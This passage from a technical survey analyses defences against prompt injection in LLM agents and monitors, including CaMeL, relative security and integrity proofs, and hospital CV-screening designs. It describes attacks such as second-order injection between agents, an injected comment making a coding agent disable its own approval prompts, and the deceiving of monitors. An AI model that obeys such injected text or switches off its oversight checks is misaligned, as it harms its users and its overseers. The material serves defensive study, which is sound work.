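CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with taint tracking. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of it, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like a function. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, with tags that record where it came from and who may receive it.
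4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A policy might refuse to email private data to someone who has no right to read it.

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but it also prevents many ordinary tasks from being completed. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, completed 31.0% of tasks, and took 26.6 seconds per run. *Kairos* (2026) also found that almost no attacks succeeded and that CaMeL became much less useful. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 37.5% of banking tasks with its policies on and about twice as many with them off, but some injections then succeeded. All four papers compare CaMeL with their own systems, so the researchers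 had little reason to tune it for the best results.

CaMeL seems to reduce task success less when it runs with stronger models and no policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In separate tests with injected instructions, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks even without CaMeL, so they were not a hard test for the newest models.

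The remaining 0.2% came from a flaw in how the agents communicated, which allowed second-order injection. In one demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, and the database contained an instruction to email the details to an outsider. The first agent kept the database's contents away from its own privileged model, but then pasted the summary into a request to a second agent. The second agent's privileged model read the request as its user's instructions and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each request separate fields for instructions and data, and by making the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. After the fix, no attack in their tests succeeded, and the two strongest models' performance fell by less than one additional percentage point.

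Even a correct version of CaMeL lets untrusted text determine which of the program's existing branches runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as hijacking the agent. In the hospital's program the branches are "invite" and "reject", so an unqualified applicant could be invited through branch steering alone.

### Relative security

Tests show only that particular attacks failed. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves limits on what an attacker can achieve against some designs, whatever text the attacker writes. Noninterference, a traditional security standard, would require that nothing an outsider observes depends on the user's private data. That rules out useful behavior such as replying to a meeting request with the times the user is free.

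Dongol's standard, relative security, compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same runtime monitor, a trusted program that allows or denies each tool call. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. Let s be the private data, x the attacker's text and Obs(s, x) everything the attacker then observes. An agent leaks the difference between s₁ and s₂ if, for some x,

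Obs(s₁, x) ≠ Obs(s₂, x).

Roughly, the agent is relatively secure if it leaks only pairs that the reference agent also leaks, perhaps in response to a different x.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarize an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a web page with the account number in its address. If the agent obeys, the attacker's server receives one address when the number is 1111 and another when it is 2222. The reference agent fetches nothing in either case, so Alice's agent is not relatively secure. Now suppose the runtime monitor revokes the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still request the page, but the monitor denies the request, so the attacker observes nothing.

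The assistant that replies to meeting requests also passes this test. An injected instruction to send the calendar reveals only what a genuine meeting request would. An injected instruction to add a password reset code does not work, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

The fence theorem generalizes the email example. If the runtime monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call, and does so no later than the first time the agent reads untrusted text, then the agent is relatively secure. This is true for any plan and for any text that the model might treat as an instruction, under these assumptions:

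- The revoked tools stay revoked. In an extension of the theorem, the agent can have them back in a fresh session, after the system has cleared the untrusted text from the model's input.
- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing cannot depend on private data or on the runtime monitor's responses.
- The attacker observes the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any denied requests.
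- A trusted program carries out the plan, and every tool call and untrusted read goes through the runtime monitor.
- The run ends. For an agent that runs forever, the model must not be able to keep obeying injections forever.

A proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a proof, checked the theorem. The theorem's first assumption is easy to violate when an agent runs in a loop. If the hospital's agent read one CV, got its email tool back and then read another, an instruction from the earlier CV could still be in its input, so the hospital would need to start a fresh session for each applicant.

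The runtime monitor also blocks legitimate calls. An agent cannot reply to an email it has read if the monitor has revoked its email tool. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent works under the same restrictions. Dongol notes that a runtime monitor that denied every call would count as secure, so designers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

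A quarantined model has no tools to revoke, but an injection can still corrupt its answer. Suppose the plan gives the model Alice's private notes and an outsider's email, asks it for a reply, and sends that reply to the outsider. An instruction injected into the email could make the model quote the notes. CaMeL's tags would block that reply because the model had access to the notes, but they would block a reply that leaked nothing for the same reason. Tags can also miss a leak. If the plan sends the outsider "1" or "0" depending on the model's answer, both messages pass the check because they are constants, but a hijacked model can use the choice between them to reveal one fact about the notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this leak, but Dongol did not analyze it.

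### Harms other than leaks

An attacker can do harm without learning anything. Through a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, an attacker could use a comment in a source file to instruct the programming agent to turn off its own approval prompts and then run a command. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison with a reference agent to cases like this. An agent has relative integrity if everything it does under an attacker's influence is something the reference agent could also do with the same trusted inputs and possibly different untrusted text.

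Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Relative integrity still holds if the agent obeys an instruction in the invoice to change the payee to Mallory, because an invoice could have named Mallory as the payee. It fails if the agent obeys an instruction to make a second payment or delete the email, because no invoice would make the reference agent do either.

The hospital's screening program would pass this test even with a hijacked reader. An injected sentence could make the reader return 7, but a false claim of seven years in the CV would get the same result from a reader that obeyed no instructions. If the hospital instead gave the reader both the CV and the licensing board's record and asked for a single verdict, an injected instruction might make it approve someone whom the board lists as unlicensed. No false claim in the CV would make a reader that obeyed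 no instructions do that. The hospital should therefore leave the license check to ordinary code.

Dongol reaches a similar conclusion about a support desk where a model receives a customer's correct credential and an incoming email, and decides whether they match. A customer who knew the credential would get the same reply as a successful attacker, so this design passes the tests for leaks and integrity. It fails a stricter test, relative robustness, because a single email might work for every customer, while the reference agent would require each customer's own credential. In recorded plays of a prompt-injection game, one short input got past 43 model gatekeepers that Dongol selected. The remedy is for the model to extract the credential from the email without receiving the correct one, and for ordinary code to compare the two. The hospital's reader could likewise copy the license number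 from a CV for a program to look up.

### A one-bit verdict

Restricting the reader's answers limits how much a hijacked reader can reveal. An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so "approve" or "reject" carries at most one bit, and a number from 0 to 50 carries less than six. If a reader that approves or rejects applications had access to other applicants' files, someone who learned its verdict could discover at most one yes-or-no fact about them. Someone who sent 100 applications could discover up to 100 such facts, so the reader should still receive only the file it is judging.

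This limit is much less useful against an attacker who wants to control the verdict. The one bit the reader can still output decides whether the nursing applicant gets an interview or a rejection. The hospital cannot reduce the output further, because a reader with only one possible answer would provide no information, but it can limit what that bit affects.

### Readers that can only add blocks

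Suppose the hospital has fixed rules that don't depend on the CV, such as the license check and a minimum for the number of years applicants enter on a form. It could add a reader that looks for contradictions between the CV and the form, and invite an applicant only if both the rules and the reader approve. The reader could then block an applicant whom the rules would accept, but could not secure an invitation for one they had rejected.

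In this invented example, the rules stop 80% of 1,000 unqualified applicants, and the reader stops 90% of the remaining 200, so 20 get through. If every CV hijacks the reader, it stops nobody and all 200 get through. That is ten times as many, but no more than would get through with the rules alone.

The hospital might prefer a reader that can overrule the rules, because fixed rules make mistakes. For example, they might block a qualified nurse whose married name does not match the board's record. But if this reader has the final say on all 1,000 unqualified applicants and still misses 10% of them, 100 will get through.

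| Design (invented numbers) | Unqualified applicants who get through, reader working | Unqualified applicants who get through, reader hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 200 | 200 |
| Reader can only add blocks | 20 | 200 |
| Reader can overrule the rules | 100 | 1,000 |

Hijacking will probably work only some of the time. If it works in a share h of cases, and the reader otherwise misses a share m, then the share of unqualified applicants who get past the reader is

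h + (1 − h)m.

If h and m are both 10%, this comes to 19%. The reader that can only add blocks would let 38 people through, compared with 190 for the reader that can overrule the rules.

This protection depends on how good the rules are. If the hospital dropped the license check because the reader seemed to make it unnecessary, a hijacked reader would let more people through than before. Some policies also leave nothing for rules to check. If the hospital had no form and required only that the CV show five years of experience, a hijacked reader would approve everyone and no rule would stop them.

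### A second reader

The hospital could add another reader that can also only add blocks. If each reader misses 10% of the 200 people who pass the rules, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m),

where m is 0.1 and ρ is the correlation between the two readers' mistakes. With independent mistakes, ρ is 0 and two people get through. With a correlation of 0.5, 11 get through. If the readers always make the same mistakes, ρ is 1 and 20 get through, so the second reader adds nothing.

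Two readers whose errors are weakly correlated on ordinary CVs can still fail together under attack, because an attacker can look for a text that misleads both. In tests for *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), one attack evaded two checkers that used different models and received different forms of the same input. The share of texts that fooled the first reader but are caught by the second is therefore a more useful measure than the second reader's overall accuracy.

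### False blocks and deliberate ones

Every reader that can add blocks will also block some qualified people. In the invented example, suppose 10,000 qualified nurses apply, all of them pass the rules, and each reader wrongly blocks 2% of the qualified people it assesses. One reader stops 180 unqualified applicants but also blocks 200 qualified ones. An independent second reader stops 18 more unqualified applicants and blocks another 196 qualified ones. The second reader may still be worth having if hiring an unqualified nurse is dangerous enough, but it blocks far more qualified applicants for each unqualified one it stops. Jacob and colleagues warn that prompt-injection detectors need an extremely low false-positive rate, which many existing ones do not achieve.

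An attacker may also want to cause a block. Applicants who trigger one with their own CVs harm only themselves, but they could harm a rival if the same reader handled both CVs or if they could add text to the rival's file, for example in a reference letter. Jacob and colleagues tested this kind of attack on their shopping agent, using a hostile review meant to stop it from buying a product. Separate readers and median scores limit such attacks when the attacker controls only one document among many, but they do not help a candidate whose only reference is hostile.

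Relative security and relative integrity do not guarantee that a legitimate action will go ahead, and some safeguards let an attacker stop one. If a runtime monitor allows an agent one email per task, an injected instruction can use up that email before the agent sends the one its user wanted. Human approval can fail in the same way. If Alice approves the use of the email tool, a hijacked agent can use her approval to send a different message, and her own reply never goes out. If she instead approves the exact text, the agent can send only that text. Dongol proves that every approved reply then goes out eventually, as long as injections can trigger only the email tool and the model does not keep following them forever.

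The hospital could send blocked applications to a recruiter instead of rejecting them automatically. In the invented example, the recruiter would have 380 applications to review with one reader, more than half of them from qualified nurses, and 594 with two independent readers. Attackers could increase the workload by submitting applications designed to trigger blocks, which would give a tired recruiter more chances to approve the wrong person.

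If a recruiter can release a blocked application and the reader cannot, the hospital should be careful about what the recruiter reads. A hijacked reader could write a persuasive case for approving an application. It would be safer for the reader to choose a reason from a fixed list and point to the relevant lines of the CV, which the recruiter can then read in the original.

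## Can a monitor with fully separated instructions still be deceived?

Suppose a hospital screens nurses' CVs with a monitor whose instructions are completely separate from the text it judges, so no sentence in a CV can change its task. The hospital removes names, and two nurses send identically worded CVs that claim seven years' experience. One nurse has seven years and the other has two. The monitor receives the same policy p and the same text x each time, so it returns the same verdict V(p, x), which is wrong for one of them. Better separation can't help, because the CVs don't show which nurse is telling the truth.

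### Noninterference

Noninterference is the strictest standard for keeping untrusted people from influencing a system, and Dongol found it too strict for agents that handle private data. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined it for groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first does affects what the second sees. According to SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer worked, the idea has been quite successful as a foundation for military systems that hold information at several levels of secrecy.

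In the formal version, a machine receives a sequence w of commands from its users. Let wᵤ be what user u sees afterward, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with u if

wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ for every w.

For example, suppose the members of G can create, change and delete a file that does not exist at the start. If they do not interfere with u, the machine must always show u that the file does not exist, whatever they have done.

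Now let G be the nursing applicants and u the recruiter who reads the verdicts. Deleting the applicants' commands removes every CV, so a monitor that met this standard would be useless, because the recruiter would have to see the same thing whether or not anyone had applied.

A CV can affect its own verdict, but the hospital can still require noninterference for the rest of the system. Applicants should have no effect on the policy's wording, the licensing board's records, or one another's verdicts.

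Li, Mao and Zdancewic argue in *Information Integrity Policies* that noninterference is also too weak in practice. If a hospital employee typed "fifty years" instead of "five years" in the policy, the policy would be wrong even though no outsider had influenced it.

### Endorsement

*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) points out that many programs considered secure need to break noninterference in limited ways. One way is endorsement, which *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden) defines as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that has influenced it. The programmer marks a point where the program may use an untrusted value in a trusted decision.

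Askarov and Myers give the example of a service that must not release new data before a certain time. The program compares the time of the request with the release time. If the requester can supply the request time, they can claim a later one and get the data early. As in the attacks on non-control data, the program runs as written and the rule is intact, but the attacker controls the outcome.

Suppose the service instead lets people specify any request time in the past. The program can first check that the time is in the past and then endorse it. Askarov and Myers call this checked endorsement and write it as

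endorse(x) if e then c₁ else c₂.

The program treats x as trusted only in branch c₁, which runs if the check e succeeds. The check may use x, but everything else it uses must be trusted. The rules therefore reject a program that treats u as trusted because it equals u′ if an attacker can write both.

The hospital would make that mistake if it accepted a CV's claim of seven years of experience because the applicant had also written seven on the application form. It can, however, check a license number against the board's register. It could also confirm the nurse's experience with a former employer, as long as it did not get the employer's phone number from the CV.

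*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) states that no check can endorse any value that appears only in untrusted content, because every check needs evidence from outside that content. The study's agent could read such a value and report it as untrusted, but it failed tasks that required using it in an action. Inviting a nurse because of an unconfirmed claim is such an action.

A person can also endorse an untrusted value. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, lets a value from an untrusted source reach a sensitive action only after the user confirms it. But *PerMIT* acknowledges that what users see on the screen can influence what they type next, which the system treats as trusted. If a recruiter confirms "seven years" after reading only the CV, the confirmation adds no evidence that the figure is correct.

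Noninterference no longer holds once a program allows endorsement, and a programmer can put an endorsement in the wrong place. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a password checker that endorses a user's guess and compares it with the real password. The usual rules would let faulty code pass in the real password as the guess, so someone who did not know the password could log in. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore forbid a program to endorse information that its supposed provider could not have seen.

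*The LLMbda Calculus* makes every endorsement an explicit step in an agent's program, so a reviewer can find them all. It also proves that endorsing a value relaxes the protection against untrusted influence without weakening the protection of secrets. When the hospital acts on a monitor's verdict, it endorses one bit that the CV has influenced. Marking that step would show where the hospital needs a check, though the verdict could still be wrong.

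### Changing the policy while the text stays the same

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, propose a standard that allows a verdict to depend on the text. They distinguish "attribution confusion", where an agent mistakes injected text for its user's instructions, from "judgment manipulation", where the text distorts a decision without giving an order. These correspond closely to hijacking and deception. To rule out the second, they require that

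J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where q is the user's request, d is the untrusted text, J is the decision, and δ is any addition that does not change the correct answer. Their example is a research paper that praises itself. The praise does not improve the research, so it should not improve the review. They conclude that CaMeL fully protects an agent's instructions but does not meet this requirement, because a biased review needs no forbidden tool call.

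The requirement is harder to apply to lies. If the correct answer depends on the nurse's true experience, a false claim of seven years does not change that answer, so the monitor would have to ignore a lie it cannot detect. If the correct answer depends on what the CV states, the claim does change the answer, and a monitor that relies on the claim meets the requirement.

The earlier test, which keeps the CV fixed and changes the policy, avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to know the truth. The table shows what should happen with four CVs from a licensed nurse who has two years' experience and speaks no Portuguese.

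| CV and monitor | Five years required | One year required | Five years and Portuguese required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful CV, monitor works | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| False claim of seven years, monitor deceived | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Truthful CV with an instruction, monitor completely hijacked | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Truthful CV with a request to count three years of volunteer work, monitor agrees | Approve | Approve | Reject |

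The test detects the complete hijacking, but it gives the same results for the false claim and the request about volunteer work. The applicant might have deceived the monitor about what counts as experience, or hijacked it by rewriting a rule. *On Task, Off Track* studies injections that can leave much of the legitimate task in place, and a monitor under such an injection would also follow most changes of policy.

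A more specific change can help, such as adding a sentence to the policy that says volunteer work does not count. If the monitor now rejects the nurse, it had probably used the applicant's suggestion to fill a gap in the policy. If it still approves, the CV may have overridden a written rule. But the hospital has to guess which rule to change, and the monitor might have failed to apply the new sentence for some other reason.

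Partial hijacking requires repeated runs. Choose one policy under which the CV's claims call for approval and another under which they call for rejection. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of runs in which the monitor approves under each. The difference

C = a₁ − a₂

measures how much the policy controls the verdict. It is 1 for a monitor that always applies the policy and 0 for one that is completely hijacked. If an instruction to approve works in a share h of runs and the monitor otherwise makes no mistakes, C = 1 − h. When h is 10%, the hospital needs 29 independent runs under the second policy for a 95% chance of seeing even one hijacked approval. Ordinary mistakes also lower C, so the hospital should run the same CV without the suspicious sentence for comparison.

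A monitor with perfectly separated instructions could score 1 on every CV, including the one that falsely claims seven years.

### Evidence from language-model judges

Much of the relevant evidence concerns language-model judges, which score or rank text such as exam answers or the output of other models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works and reviewed 45 in detail. It reports failures across model families, scoring formats and uses. Some of these failures begin in the text being judged, but others begin in training or in the scoring rules, and separating the policy from the text does not prevent those. For example, if an attacker can change the policy itself, a separate channel will deliver the altered policy.

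Proving who sent the text does not prevent deception either. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that digital signatures and encrypted channels cannot stop an author from misleading a judge, because the hostile content is part of a legitimate submission. A valid signature on a dishonest CV proves only that the applicant sent it and that nobody altered it. In their tests, robustness depended heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt and the choice of model, and no defense was best on all three of security, ordinary performance and cost.

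No 2026 study seems to have measured how many of a monitor's wrong verdicts come from embedded instructions and how many from misleading content. Qu and colleagues define the two problems but report no measurements. The SecPO tests aimed at producing a wrong medical diagnosis come closer, but they used injected instructions. Researchers could prepare three versions of each document (the original, one with an embedded instruction and one with misleading content) and run each under several policies. Without such figures, it is hard to estimate how many errors better separation would remove.

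### A spam filter that takes no orders

The classic spam filter, called naive Bayes, has no instructions for an email to override. It learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate email, adds up the evidence from all the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. If an email included an instruction to let it through, the filter would count those words like any others.

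Spammers beat such filters anyway, by adding words that are common in legitimate email and disguising words that are common in spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game in which each change to a message has a cost for the spammer and getting the message through has a value. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, and makes them only if their total cost is less than that value.

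Suppose a message scores 3 points above the threshold and each innocent word the spammer adds lowers its score by 0.5. Six words are enough to get it through. If each word lowers the spammer's utility by 1 and getting the message through raises it by 20, the spammer will add them.

The researchers tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They compared an ordinary filter with one that expected the spammer to adapt. The second filter worked out which original messages a spammer would have turned into the one it received, and added up their probabilities:

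P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x with A(x) = x′,

where A(x) is the version of message x that the spammer would send. The table gives the number of spam messages that each filter missed in one setting.

| What the spammer could do | Ordinary filter | Filter that expected changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totaling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
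| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message when the spammer could add 20 words. The other filter recovered almost all the lost performance and wrongly blocked at most one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter.

However, this filter knew the spammer's costs and strategy, and the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the first of these scenarios, the two sides never settled into stable strategies. Words that the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them. Those words then began to look innocent again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

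In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek considered it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly. But they found that attackers could efficiently learn enough about some simple classifiers to construct attacks, so keeping a filter secret may not protect it for long.

A hospital classifier trained on old applications would face the same pressure. Adding a favored keyword to a CV takes almost no effort, while getting a false entry into the licensing board's register would be difficult and risky. Basing the verdict on facts that are hard to fake therefore gives applicants less reason to adapt, even when the classifier is simple.

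### Policies that no program can apply exactly

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for some policies, a filter can never become perfect, however much its designers improve it. They use "guard" for a program that examines finished text and "monitor" only for one that watches actions.

The theorem concerns a generator, such as a language model, which produces text from a prompt and some random choices. A policy B is the set of forbidden texts. The policy is decidable if some algorithm can always correctly determine whether any given text belongs to B. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. According to the theorem, if the generator can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

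1. Suppose the policy is decidable. A guard can run the algorithm on each text and block exactly those in B, so an exact guard exists.
2. Now suppose an exact guard exists, and take any text w. Try every combination of prompt and random choices in a fixed order until the generator produces w. This search always ends, because the generator can produce every string.
3. Give the guard w and the prompt that produced it. Because the guard is exact, it blocks w if w is in B and passes it otherwise. Steps 2 and 3 together are an algorithm that decides the policy.

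If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could correct them with a list and get an algorithm that decides the policy. A guard that never passes a forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

An algorithm can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would ever perform a harmful action. Given any program, someone could write a second one that silently runs the first and deletes a hospital's records if the first ever stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether the second program was harmful could also tell whether the first would stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

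Watching a program's actions is easier than predicting them. A monitor can let the second program run and stop it just before it deletes anything. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can be exact if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action. This advantage disappears when the harm comes from text that the program delivers, such as the false pressure report in the study by Aljumaily and colleagues, because the monitor then has to judge the text.

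The theorem does not rule out an exact guard for the hospital. If CVs have a maximum length, only finitely many are possible, and a guard could in principle hold a list of the correct verdicts. The theorem does not establish whether anyone could produce that list. But the list could cover only policies about what a CV states. It could not show whether a nurse really has five years' experience, because that is not a property of the text, as the two identical CVs show.

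Amer and colleagues also emphasize that their theorem sets no minimum average error. Suppose texts arrive at random from a fixed distribution. For any small positive δ, some finite set of texts has a total probability greater than 1 − δ. A guard could pass the permitted texts in this set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden text and would block a permitted one with a probability below δ. Even an undecidable policy can therefore have a guard that is almost always right in ordinary use, although no single algorithm can build such guards for every finite set.

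Attackers choose their texts deliberately, so a low average error may say little about them. If attackers account for a share α of uses, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least

ασλ.

Suppose 1% of applicants try to deceive the hospital's monitor, half of them succeed, and each success costs at least $10,000. The expected loss is then at least $50 per application, even if the monitor makes no mistakes on the other 99%.
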